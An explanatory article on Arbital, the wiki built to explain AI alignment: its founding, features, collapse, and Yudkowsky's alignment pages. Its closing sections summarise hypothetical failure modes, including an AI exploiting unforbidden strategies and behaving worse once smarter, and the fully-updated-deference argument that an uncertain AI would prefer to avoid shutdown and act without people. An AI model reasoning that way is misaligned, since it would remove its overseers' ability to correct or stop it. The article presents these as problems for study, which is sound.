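# Arbital, the wiki built to explain AI alignment, and why it did not sustain itself

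## What Arbital was and how the company ended

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, starting with AI alignment, the problem of building advanced artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its makers intended and lets them correct it when they got something wrong. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of such systems since the early 2000s, started work on the site in January 2015. It was a wiki, a site whose users can write and edit the pages. Its basic unit was the concept page, which explained one idea. Other pages could link to it, and authors would keep it current, unlike a dated blog post. Yudkowsky wrote a large number of these pages on alignment, but few other people wrote much. The company behind the site closed in early 2018, and the public pages moved to LessWrong in February 2025.

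LessWrong is a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It is the main meeting place of the rationalists, a loose community of people who want to reason better and who took up worries about AI early. Arbital found its investors in or near that community, and later looked there for most of its users. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched it on new software only in late 2017. Arbital operated almost entirely between those dates.

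Yudkowsky worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) ranked technical alignment research first among the institute's priorities and reported that Yudkowsky was dividing his time between that research and writing about alignment theory. Arbital was a separate company, though he used it for his alignment writing.

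A wiki is self-sustaining when people other than its founders read, correct and add to its pages, and keep doing so without the founders pushing them or paying for it. Wikipedia reached that point, but Arbital did not in the three years its company lasted.

### The idea and the five-stage plan

In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone can quickly find the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia, but an ordinary reader who wants to understand Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, finds a page of dense equations. An explanation that suits a programmer loses a high school student, and one that suits the student bores a mathematician. Wikipedia could not simply add more versions of each article, because its readers search for the obvious name and extra versions would make the right one harder to find. Yudkowsky wanted a site that took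 account of what each reader already knew. More ambitiously, he hoped that people would one day have each argument once, in one place, with a record of who believed what, and that "just check Arbital" would settle a dispute about the state of a debate as Wikipedia settles one about Melbourne's population.

Most of the company's history comes from one account, *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 30 January 2018). Andreev warned that his memory for dates was fuzzy. Yudkowsky and the two other main team members reviewed the text before he posted it, so it is probably reliable on the order of events, but its judgements are his own.

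Andreev had at first turned the idea down when Yudkowsky pitched it to him around the summer of 2014. He took it for some kind of software for mapping knowledge, looked for earlier attempts and found a "huge graveyard" of them. Most were hobby projects and a few looked serious, but as far as he could tell none had succeeded. Yudkowsky originally called the project Zanaduu as a joke about these precedents, after Xanadu, the hypertext system that Ted Nelson conceived in the 1960s and that never came into wide use.

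By January 2015 Andreev had spent some time looking for a decent startup idea without finding one, and he changed his mind. He reasoned that Yudkowsky's idea probably had something good in it, given Yudkowsky's track record, and that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. But Andreev meant to create a for-profit consumer company, which needs many users, and he later said it was a big mistake to start without knowing who the first ten or hundred would be.

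Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev did all the coding. It took until about the summer of 2015 for Andreev to feel that he understood the whole of what he was building. The plan set out five problems, which the two men meant to solve in roughly this order, with some overlap:

1. Explanations. Each page would teach one concept, and the site would put pages into an order that suited the particular reader.
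2. Debate. People would blog and comment on the site, and the discussion of any one question would happen in one place.
3. Notifications. Readers would hear about replies and new articles, and writers about comments and proposed edits.
4. Rating. The site would work out which pages, explanations and comments were good, and resist people who tried to game the result. Andreev thought that a real solution could replace review services such as Yelp.
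5. Karma. The site would score the users themselves, and settle what a score allowed someone to do and how far a reputation earned in mathematics should count in, say, art.

Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page description of the system, which was still unpublished when Andreev wrote his account. Explanations and debate were the only parts that ever became the company's main focus. The company had left for last a way to identify good pages and good writers, and it never got to that work.

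### Why a site about AI safety turned to mathematics

At the end of 2015 Andreev launched a private beta for MIRI. A designer, Greg Schwartz, had spent several sessions with him simplifying the screens and urging him to drop features. Andreev was excited that people other than Yudkowsky would finally use Arbital, but others at MIRI slowly began using it only "many many months later".

About a year into the work, Yudkowsky posted an appeal for investors on Arbital itself, writing that one programmer could not finish the project. Only people he and Andreev had invited could comment or edit then, because the site did not yet have features for managing a crowd. Two more engineers, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, joined around April 2016. Eric Bruylant, who had experience with the Wikipedia community, worked part time writing guidelines and running a chat channel for contributors.

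When the team grew, Arbital also changed its main subject. The founders still most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site only about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not be widely used and that its content would not be widely accepted. It would certainly not become the next Wikipedia. So they set out to build a general site for explanations and chose intuitive explanations of mathematics as the main topic for 2016.

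*Arbital* (Andreev, 2015), the site's front description, shows how far the emphasis had moved from AI alignment by its last revision in August 2016. It presented the site as a place for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations" and did not include AI safety among the subjects to follow, which were computer science, physics, statistics, economics, health and e-sports.

The reasoning was plausible, since in 2016 a body of work by one author, on a topic that many academics still regarded as fringe, could easily have looked like a personal site. But the company now had to find people who would write about mathematics without pay, while AI alignment, the one subject on which it had a committed and prolific author, became a sideline. The team invited contributors, held a writing party and asked well-known members of the community for showcase pages. These efforts produced some good pages but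 attracted too few writers to keep the site growing. By January 2018 Andreev thought the concern about looking fringe no longer applied. He wrote that AI safety had become respectable enough to support a site, and that if he ever worked in this area again he would return to the original idea of a place for Yudkowsky and others to explain the subject.

### Money, and who was in charge

In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors in a pre-seed round, the small first investment a startup raises before its product is proven. Most invested because of Yudkowsky, and a few because they knew Andreev. In December the team expected the money to last at least a year.

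How the site would make money was much less clear. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016; "alexei" is Andreev's username) described the strategy as building something valuable, getting lots of users and then looking for a way to make money from it. When readers of the postmortem asked about a business model, Andreev answered that the team had planned to make a lot of money, but that the steps between what they were building and any income were too indirect.

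Also around August, the three engineers concluded that things were not going well. They depended on Yudkowsky to say which features to build and how each should work. When they tried to do something their own way, he often overruled them. Andreev recalled that Yudkowsky always had a decent reason, but thought both sides had merit in many of these cases. The engineers could not predict what Yudkowsky would want next, and he was not in the office every day, so they often sat waiting for him. A standing disagreement about how soon to put the product in front of users underlay these problems. The three decided to make the product decisions themselves and consult him only occasionally.

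For about a year and a half, Yudkowsky decided what Arbital should be but held no executive post there. When a reader of the postmortem asked what his official role had been, the answer was "Advisor." The answer to a further question was that advisers do not commonly have such far-reaching control over what a founder does. Yudkowsky was also listed as an adviser in the December 2016 announcement, which credited him with the original idea and the vision behind the first version. Andreev, the founder who did hold an executive post, was building features that he did not always understand. He concluded that whoever runs a project should never do anything that makes no sense to them.

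Once Yudkowsky was no longer in charge of the product, all three engineers shared responsibility for it. They argued over what to build, down to minute details, and their work slowed.

### From mathematics to discussion to blogging

The team took about a month to decide that it could not build a large community around mathematics. It then chose to skip the rest of the explanations stage and go straight to debate. *Arbital: fixing online discussion* (alexei, 2016) had already sketched this idea in January 2016, when the site had only a basic comment system out of the features it described. The central feature was now the claim, a page that states a proposition and lets users record how probable they think it is or how far they agree. People would blog on Arbital, turn the points they argued over into claims and reuse one another's claims, so that anyone could see where opinions differed.

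Arbital seemed to have a ready audience among rationalists. In late November, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016) had set off a long argument among them about the decline of LessWrong, which had left them without a common place to talk. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, was also advising Arbital. On 20 December, alexei and Eric B offered Arbital as the solution. Their best guess was that LessWrong would at some point become an archive and Arbital its official replacement, but they were still running a closed beta and letting people in a few at a time.

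They also wrote that Arbital's first goal had been to create a central place for explanations of mathematics, which had let them build a wiki and learn to work as a team. In Andreev's later account, AI safety was the primary topic from the start, and mathematics was the way to make it respectable. His account fits better with what the founders did in 2015, when they planned for the staff of an alignment institute to be their first users. The December text was a pitch to new users and left out the first year.

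Arbital focused on discussion for only a few months. At the beginning of 2017, Andreev burned out and took a month off, which he spent playing video games. He came back convinced that most rationalists would not put serious work into improving online debate, even though they said they wanted it to be better. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep working on discussion. With Salamon mediating, the three considered running two projects side by side, but Rogstad and Zolayvar eventually left.

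Andreev continued alone with what he called Arbital 2.0. His new principle was to give people a better tool for something they already did, in this case blogging. In the spring, Andreev (2017) told LessWrong readers in *What's up with Arbital?* that the attempts at explanations and debate had not worked and that he was starting on a blogging platform. He added that the existing site would stay up because Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment on it, and that MIRI would probably take it over if the venture failed altogether.

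Andreev pictured the new platform as a Tumblr for mathematicians, who had almost no blogging software that handled mathematical notation well. Each user could run several channels on different topics, so that a reader could follow someone's mathematics and skip their politics. He wrote to more than a hundred mathematics bloggers and got a fair number of enthusiastic replies. Once the platform had users, he planned to return to the original five stages in order. But around the summer he became unable to work on it, which he later attributed to a second burnout. By the end of the year, the software was about 70 per cent done by his estimate, but he conceded that the project lacked the momentum to succeed.

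### When did Arbital end?

The LessWrong team's *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) dates the end of the project to 2017, but on 30 January 2018 Andreev wrote that he was still shutting the company down and that its software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. The two dates are consistent if the first refers to the project and the second to the legal company. Organised work on the wiki stopped when the team split in early 2017, and Andreev spent the rest of that year on a separate product with its own code. The company existed for at least a few weeks after that. The website stayed online for years longer, although it grew slower and eventually stopped letting people log in.

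Burnout and a divided team are enough to explain why a small startup closed, but not why the wiki depended on it so heavily. The software worked, Yudkowsky was still adding pages in 2017, and interest in AI safety was rising. Yet pages written by an expert did not attract the writers and editors who would have kept them going.

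## How an Arbital page worked

Yudkowsky complained that one Wikipedia page cannot suit every reader. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, he also described what happens when a reader meets a word she does not know. She clicks on it without knowing what she will get, or types it into a search engine if it is not a link. She then lands on another page, which may assume still other things she has never learnt. The only systematic solution Yudkowsky could point to was a series of college courses in which each textbook assumes the earlier ones.

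On the site he imagined, the same reader would hover over the word to see a summary and, if that didn't help, open the least technical version of its page. If she still didn't understand, she would press a button labelled "Plot a learning path to this concept". Most of Arbital's unusual features served one of these steps.

### The parts of a page

Arbital gave every page a title, an address, a text and a one-sentence teaser, which the site called clickbait. Authors arranged the pages in a hierarchy. Andreev's *Arbital features* (2015) describes a child page as an essential part of its parent, as a chapter is part of a textbook or addition is part of arithmetic. Tags made looser connections. A review of a chemistry textbook, for example, would be tagged with the textbook's page but would not be its child. Every tag was itself a page, and under Arbital's authoring guide a tag was appropriate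 if somebody studying its subject would want to read the tagged page. The tag "natural numbers" would therefore suit a page on the Peano axioms, which define the natural numbers, but not a page that merely uses natural numbers.

Requisites showed readers what to read first, which neither device did. Any page could be a requisite, and Arbital marked each one as not known, known or wanted for each reader. The default was not known. Readers changed this by marking a page as understood, working through a path or answering a questionnaire. Authors listed the requisites that a page required and the ones it taught. For example, a page on integrals would require derivatives.

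Lenses were tabs that let a single address hold several explanations of the same thing. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, while a lens explained the same idea with tangents and pictures. Lenses could also hold exercises or links to good explanations elsewhere. Arbital told people who disputed a page's conclusion to vote against it or write a separate page rather than add a lens. But a lens could displace the main page. In the documentation's example, a rambling page about a television series has 150 likes, and somebody writes a better one as a lens, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon takes first place. The team does not seem to have settled which version should come first initially. The main page was always the most technical one according to the authoring guide, but the page on lenses said it should suit its most likely readers, so a page on addition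 would start in plain words.

When a reader hovered over a greenlink on an unfamiliar word, a small window opened with a summary of the linked page. Authors could write more than one summary for a page. *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the main page on that topic, has a plain summary about a murder. At first Professor Plum seems twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be guilty, but the victim turns out to have been poisoned, and Plum is only a quarter as likely as Scarlet to use poison. Two times a quarter is a half, so Plum is now half as likely as Scarlet to be the murderer. A second summary, for technical readers, gives the same calculation in symbols. The authoring guide advised against making an idea a requisite if readers could pick it up from the greenlink summary alone.

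A redlink was a link to a page that nobody had written yet. In *Author's guide to Arbital*, Andreev (2016) suggested that newcomers without a topic of their own fill in a redlink, and referred them to the front page's list of most-wanted pages. Kai Weynberg commented that he could not find the list.

### Paths and hidden text

A guide, or path, put pages in order. Arbital could generate one by working backwards from what the reader wanted to learn:

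1. Collect the requisites that the reader wants and drop any that the reader already knows.
2. For each one left, find a page that teaches it. If several pages do, a scoring function chooses among them and, other things being equal, prefers the page with fewer requirements.
3. Look up what the chosen pages themselves require, drop what the reader knows, and repeat until nothing is missing.
4. Turn the resulting tree into a list in which every requisite comes before the pages that depend on it. Where pages require one another in a circle, break the circle arbitrarily.

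A reader who wanted to learn about integrals would get one page if they already knew derivatives. Otherwise, they would first get a page on derivatives, preceded by whatever that page required. Authors who disliked the resulting path could add requirements or force a particular page onto it.

Conditional text then changed the wording of a page for different readers. Andreev's guide for authors was itself written this way. One passage in its source begins:

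`%%!knows-requisite(Author's guide to Arbital: Advanced):`

The exclamation mark means "not", so the text between the colon and the closing pair of percent signs appears only to readers who have not marked the advanced features as known. Here, that text recommends a guide to those features. It sits inside a larger block that appears only to people who know the basics. Complete beginners instead see an invitation to start with the basics. According to Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge*, the site could also replace formulas with words for people who do not read logical notation.

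Authors had to type all this by hand. When somebody asked about the percent signs in a comment on Arbital's page about markup, someone replied that they were a "totally made up, arbitrary syntax that makes no sense".

### Comments, likes and claims

Readers could select a few words on a page and attach a comment to them. On a page that taught Bayes' rule to people with little mathematics, Eric Rogstad, one of Arbital's engineers, flagged the word "isomorphic" as too advanced, and the text now reads "structurally identical". Readers could also ask a question, which became its own page with room for answers. *Arbital postmortem* describes this as a "pretty nifty" system that the team could hardly test, because almost nobody was there to ask questions.

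A like meant that a page did its job well, whether or not the reader agreed with it. In Andreev's example, a long, well-sourced post denying that humans cause global warming deserves a like even from a reader who rejects its conclusion. Likes moved a page up the search results and were supposed to earn its author karma.

Readers used a separate voting system to show whether they agreed with a claim. Probability votes were for factual propositions, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", and approval votes were for recommendations, such as that countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin. Votes were public, and readers could hover over a cluster of them to see who had voted. Authors could embed a claim's voting bar in other pages so that people did not have to start over each time the same question came up. Voting was of little use on a site about mathematics, and by August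 2016, shortly before the turn to discussion, the team had hidden the description of votes from its feature overview.

### Two readers of the guide to Bayes' rule

The guide to Bayes' rule was the team's main demonstration of how these parts worked together. Suppose a student who is unsure of his algebra and a programmer who reads algebra easily both open the guide. Neither has used Arbital before, so the site marks every requisite as not known for both.

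Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide opens with the question "Which case fits you best?" and offers four answers. Each answer sets or clears the "wanted" mark on two requisites, one for the different forms of the rule and one for its implications. The combination of marks determines what the reader sees next.

| The reader wants | Different forms | Implications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | not wanted | not wanted | 3 pages |
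| The basics at speed, and reads algebra easily | wanted | not wanted | 1 fast page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | not wanted | wanted | 8 pages |
| Everything | wanted | wanted | 12 pages |

The student chooses the first answer and gets three pages built around an invented disease, Diseasitis. In a group of patients, 20 per cent have it. A test turns black for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy. The problem is to find how likely a patient is to be sick if the test turns black. The first page uses whole numbers. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those turn the test black, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those do. So 18 of the 42 black tests, or about 43 per cent, come from sick patients.

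The second page, Yudkowsky's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (2016), replaces the patients with red and blue water going over a waterfall. The student has just come from the first page, so he sees a line telling him that this is the Diseasitis problem again. Somebody who arrived from a search engine would not see that line and would get the medical problem written out in full. Another line, announcing a faster way to the answer, appears only to readers who have done it the slow way. The faster way uses odds, which compare two quantities directly. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a sick patient is three times as likely to turn the test black, so

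(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4).

Three sick patients for every four healthy ones makes three out of seven, which is 43 per cent again.

The third page, Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), states and proves the general rule that the prior odds times the relative likelihoods give the posterior odds. A notice at the top, saying that readers should have seen the other two pages first, is hidden from the student because he has seen them. Partway down, readers on the 12-page path are told that they will read more about the strength of evidence later. The student's path doesn't include that later page, so he sees a link instead. His path ends here, so he also doesn't see a paragraph near the end that congratulates readers and suggests a break before they continue.

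The programmer chooses the second answer and goes to Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*. The page uses the same patients as an example, but it multiplies the odds at once and moves on to notation and proof. It then extends the rule to more than two possibilities. Half the coins in a bathtub are fair, a third land heads a quarter of the time, and a sixth land heads three quarters of the time. She draws one and flips it three times, getting heads, tails, heads. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 : 2 : 1 by the relative likelihoods of each throw gives 24 : 6 : 9, so the probability that the coin is fair is 8/13, or about 62 per cent. The programmer reads fewer pages than the student but gets more mathematics, as the student's three pages have no example like this one.

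If either reader has chosen badly, they can click "Say what?" for a slower page or "Go faster" for a quicker one. On Wikipedia, both would have opened the same article and had to work out alone which parts to skip and what to look up.

The two marks are an odd way to describe these readers. They record what somebody wants to read about, but the guide uses one combination, forms without implications, to represent a person who is good at algebra and in a hurry. Arbital's authoring guide describes a version of the guide, probably an earlier one, that sorted readers mostly by four levels of mathematical knowledge and also asked about logic and calculus. The team made several versions over a few months, changing features and trying to get more readers to finish.

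Nobody established how much the routing helped readers. Many people read the guide and loved it, but Andreev could not tell whether to credit the format or Yudkowsky's writing, and he doubted that readers could appreciate having been spared a worse page. The routing did make editing harder. Unlike Wikipedia editors, who change the text that everyone will read, Arbital editors had to keep several versions of a passage intact without seeing them side by side. Tom Voltz, a reader, proposed a small change to the third page and then reported that he seemed to have broken it, because the raw code was showing in the text.

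### Why the system needed so many pages

The guide's four answers use 13 different pages to cover one theorem. The eight-page path includes all of the three-page path, and the 12-page path includes all of the eight-page path, so the authors reused much of the material. But the path system was of little use until writers had also covered the neighbouring ideas.

At step 2 of the procedure, a requisite that no page teaches leaves a gap in the path. If only one page teaches it, the scoring function has no alternatives to compare, and every reader gets the same explanation. The third page of the Bayes path, which covered the odds form of the rule, had a small gap of this kind. A reader named Dewi Morgan noticed that it linked to a definition of probability but not to one of odds, and had to guess what "odds" meant.

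A reader's marks had the same weakness. The site started with no information about a newcomer, and what it recorded during one guide was useful only if another guide required some of the same things. *Google Maps for knowledge* gives the example of a blog post on social networks that lists graph theory as a requisite. A reader who does not know graph theory can learn it on the site and come back. This works only if someone has already written the whole sequence on graph theory at a level this reader can follow.

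The procedure also assumed that two pages teaching the same requisite were interchangeable, but the Bayes pages were not. The second page refers back to the patients on the first, and the third relies on the waterfall from the second. If one of them were replaced by an equally good page with a different example, the next page would stop making sense. Authors used conditional text to fix this, but only for combinations of pages they had anticipated. Writing interchangeable explanations is hard, and this put off some of the people Arbital hoped to recruit.

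*Arbital postmortem* says the team spent far too long trying to make about 30 pages "work in just the right way". Yudkowsky was consistently dissatisfied, exceptions accumulated, and the team could not agree on what kinds of thing a requisite should be. For example, the writer of a note on the guide's closing page complained that finishing the guide marked the proof of Bayes' rule as a requisite. The writer thought it should have marked a technical understanding of the rule and left the site to work out that a proof belonged in the path. Andreev thought that more pages, and more people building explanations, would have settled many of these arguments. That seems right, because with only one well-developed subject, the engineers had no good way to tell a general solution from one that happened to suit Bayes' rule.

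Arbital's authoring guide recommended starting with something small and basic enough to finish within a year, because Yudkowsky had found that filling a field with short placeholder pages and expanding them later was not much fun. The advice was sensible for anyone who wanted to complete an explanation, but it tended to produce separate, carefully finished explanations, while the path system needed connected ones. A short Wikipedia article about a town is useful on the day somebody writes it, even if no neighbouring town has an article. Without related pages to connect to, an Arbital page gave readers only what an ordinary web page would, and its editor was more complicated to use.

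### What the team built and what it only planned

Nearly all the features described so far worked, though tags and conditional text were still changing in 2016. The team had also built subscriptions, private areas for groups and a system of editorial review. Any logged-in user could write a page or propose a change, but a new page stayed off the public lists until a reviewer accepted it into the mathematics section. Users who made a few good edits could then edit most pages directly. Arbital graded pages on a scale from stub to A-Class and had tags for specific faults, such as a missing summary or a lack of examples.

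Other parts were still plans. When Yudkowsky appealed for investors, he called the Bayes guide "just a demo". The site lacked crowd management at that point, though people later did some of it by hand through the review system. The team never reached the rating and karma stages of the plan, and it never built the rewards that Yudkowsky had designed for writers. Claims let people record what they believed, but Yudkowsky said that a single organised record of every side of an argument would require solving large problems that the existing site did not address. Some of the advertised uses for paths, such as teaching a second programming language by leaving out whatever the reader knew from the first, also depended on pages that the team was not yet asking anyone to write.

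In a comment under his postmortem, Andreev estimated that the team had implemented perhaps 15 per cent of what Yudkowsky's 55-page document described, and said that exact instructions for rebuilding just that part would take around 200 pages. Someone reading about Bayes' rule would not have noticed that most of the design was missing. The main features for that reader were in place by the summer of 2016, when the site had between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of them came through a redirect from Yudkowsky's older introduction to Bayes' theorem.

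## What the alignment pages contain and who wrote them

The guide to Bayes' rule drew most of Arbital's readers, but Yudkowsky wrote much more about AI alignment. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* puts his output at about a quarter of a million words, the length of two or three ordinary books, mostly on subjects related to alignment. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), the LessWrong team dates the best of the writing to about 2015 to 2017 and also credits Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with his own research programme; and others.

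### Counting the pages

Arbital has 198 alignment pages, counting the top page, *AI alignment*, and each title in the tree beneath it once. Many titles appear in the tree more than once because a page could have several parents. Arbital's index by editor, which survives on a mirror of the site, names an author for 87 of the 198 pages. Yudkowsky is the author of 86 and Soares of one, *Corrigibility*. Arbital's index by likes lists Yudkowsky as the author of nine more, bringing his total to 95. That leaves 102 pages without a named author in this count. Some of them may be by other people, but nothing in the indexes suggests that anyone else wrote a large share.

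The index by editor also gives a rough idea of how often people edited one another's pages. It seems to omit authors' edits to their own pages, because none of its lists contains most of Yudkowsky's work. If so, the 87 alignment pages in the index each had at least one outside editor, and the other 111 had none. This is a generous measure of collaboration, since correcting a comma counts as much as adding a section.

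The two indexes include six of Christiano's pages, among them *Approval-based agents* and *Scalable AI Control*, but the tree includes none of his pages. Some are plainly blog posts, with openings about what "I've been trying to build". Arbital therefore had a second substantial writer on alignment, but he does not seem to have merged his work with Yudkowsky's pages.

Yudkowsky also outlined the subject. He compiled Arbital's list of value-alignment subjects at a research retreat, partly because he thought he might start filling it in as Arbital pages. A user who liked the list commented that the site should generate such overviews automatically, and that until it could, people had to make them by hand.

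### What the pages are for

Some pages define abilities that would make a machine hard to predict or control. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a stricter standard: an efficient agent never makes a mistake that you could have predicted. You may know that its estimate of a price will be wrong, but you cannot know whether it will be too high or too low. *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is about facing such an agent. If you could predict exactly what it would do, you would be at least as smart as it is. A chess player facing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves but could still expect to lose.

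A larger group of closely interdependent pages describes ways a design could fail. In *Edge instantiation*, somebody asks an AI to make people happy and it fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy, because the highest score lies at a strange extreme. If the programmers forbid that outcome, *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the AI will take the next best option they did not think to forbid. *Context disaster* explains why testing might miss the problem, since a design can behave well during development and much less well once the system is smarter. The LessWrong team notes in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* that researchers would now call this misgeneralisation.

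Yudkowsky also wrote pages on possible remedies and their problems. Utility indifference would make an AI indifferent to whether its makers press a button that changes its goals. A low-impact AI would avoid large bad effects by trying to avoid large effects of any kind. With mild optimisation, an AI told to paint one car pink would paint it and stop, because it would not be trying very hard to maximise its score. According to Arbital, all three were still open problems or proposals. A design could also be too restricted to be useful. For example, it might be possible to make a safe machine that reported only whether a theorem had a proof in set theory, but Yudkowsky could not see how anyone would save the world with it.

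The pages on method explain why he worked this way. *AI safety mindset* asks designers to imagine how a system could go wrong instead of how it could go right. *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends the practice behind the failure pages by arguing that many problems will not show up while an AI is still weak, so people must reason about them in advance. Yudkowsky attached an approval vote to this page so readers could rate the practice.

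These groups leave out much of the material, including a glossary and pages on what "value" means and whether an AI might contain conscious beings that suffer. *The rocket alignment problem* also falls outside them because it explains no single concept. It is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky that imagines people discussing space travel the way they discuss AI. Arbital's index lists it under four editors, while each of the two pages examined below is listed under only one.

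### "Goodhart's Curse"

The comparison with rockets returns in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, where Yudkowsky argues that enormous pressures break things that would hold in less extreme kinds of engineering. In AI, the pressure comes from searching very hard for the best option. He uses V for what people truly value and U for the measure of it that an AI has learnt. He coined the name Goodhart's Curse for the tendency of a powerful agent that maximises U to end up where U is higher than V. This can happen even if the agent isn't opposed to V, because it looks for very large values of U, and an error in U is one way to get them.

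The argument starts with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to everyone, and each bidder bids $10 plus or minus a random error. Every bid is right on average, but the winner is probably someone who bid too much. The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Yudkowsky's example has ten actions:

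| | Five good actions | Five bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| True value of each | $10 | −$20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | $2 | $100 |
| Highest of the five estimates, on average | about $12 | about $96 |
| Chance of having the highest estimate of all ten | about 10% | about 90% |

He gives the first two rows and concludes that we would probably choose a bad action. The other two rows follow from a short calculation. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero. The most promising good action therefore looks worth about 10 + 1.16 × 2 = $12, and the most promising bad one about −20 + 1.16 × 100 = $96. Each bad action has roughly a 63 per cent chance of being estimated below $12, so the chance that all five are is 0.63⁵, or about 10 per cent.

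Someone who always takes the highest estimate will therefore get, on average,

0.9 × (−$20) + 0.1 × $10 = −$17.

Choosing one of the ten at random would give −$5 on average. Although every estimate is unbiased, using them gives a worse result than ignoring them. Searching more actions makes the result even worse. With 20 actions of each kind, the best-looking bad one would seem to be worth about $167, and the chance of avoiding the bad ones would fall to about one in 10,000.

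The errors do this much damage because the largest ones are on the worst options. If the standard deviation were $2 for all ten actions, the highest estimate would almost always belong to a good one, and the chooser would be only a little disappointed. An AI that has learnt human values from examples could easily make its largest errors on the worst outcomes, because the outcomes it knows least about may include terrible ones that nobody thought to show it.

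The natural remedy is to trust noisy estimates less. A chooser who knew the average and spread of the true values (−$5 and $15) and the noise in each estimate could use Bayes' rule to correct the estimates, which would cut the $96 one to about −$3 and barely change the $12 one. But the correction depends on those figures being accurate. If someone wrongly recorded the noise on one of the bad actions as $2, that action's estimate would barely change, and it would rank first more than a third of the time. Yudkowsky objects that a search over a vast number of options will tend to find whichever figure is wrong.

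He then brings in Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For instance, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to their productivity. Those programmers had a reason to game the measure, but in Yudkowsky's version the selection of errors is enough to make a measure unreliable, even if no one games it.

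Why not tell the AI that U is only an estimate and let it improve? To answer this, he introduces a third quantity, T, the formal target that the AI is trying to estimate. The total error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

As the AI learns more, U approaches T and the first part shrinks. The second part is the mistake the programmers made when they defined the target, and no amount of learning about T will remove it.

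In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers define human values by reference to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence and listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that the best outcome under its definition is to give everyone heroin. People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about brains that the definition depends on, so it learns nothing new from them and no longer has the uncertainty that kept it away from the bad outcome.

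He considers two ways to make the uncertainty last. If the AI could never resolve it, then it would learn nothing about T from human behaviour, and it would again have no reason to listen to the shouting. If it were cautious enough to avoid every outcome that might be bad, it might never act. The programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe, and the search would find the flaws in their idea of "safe".

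The weakest part of the argument is its scope. Yudkowsky admits that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. He credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which a measure and the thing it stands for are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. If the correlation is 0.5, an option four standard deviations above the mean on the measure will, on average, be two above the mean on the real thing. That is lower than its score on the measure but still very good, and choosing the option with the highest score is the right policy. The page therefore shows that hard optimisation can turn a small mistake into a disaster, but not when it will. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a later post on LessWrong, addresses that question by separating three possible mechanisms.

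The surviving copies of Arbital's page list a parent, *Advanced safety*, but no requisites. The page nevertheless assumes some knowledge of probability, including unbiased estimates and standard deviations, and of utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them. It also relies on ideas that have their own pages, such as context disaster, moral uncertainty and tasks. Readers can follow the auction without any of these, but the middle of the page is hard to follow without knowing what a meta-utility function is. The possible solutions at the end, mild optimisation and staying close to approved examples, are mostly pointers to other pages.

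### "Problem of fully updated deference"

The heroin example contains most of the argument that Yudkowsky sets out more formally in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The page is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. One hope is that an AI unsure of its own goals would accept being switched off, because people know something about those goals that it does not. Yudkowsky replies that such an AI would do even better to learn what people know and then carry on without them.

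He first makes the case for the hope. Suppose the AI thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is right, or at least act as if they do. It starts to pursue U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

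Write c for the outcome the AI would reach by optimising the average of U₂ and U₃. Write h₂ and h₃ for the outcomes people would reach without it if U₂ or U₃ were right. The AI prefers shutting down to pursuing this compromise if

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃).

This holds even if people are less capable than the AI, as long as they know what they are aiming at. For example, suppose the AI scores 100 if it optimises the right function and 0 if it optimises the wrong one, the compromise scores 55 either way, and people on their own score 70.

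| What the AI does | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Optimises U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Optimises the average | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns more, then acts | 95 | 95 | 95 |

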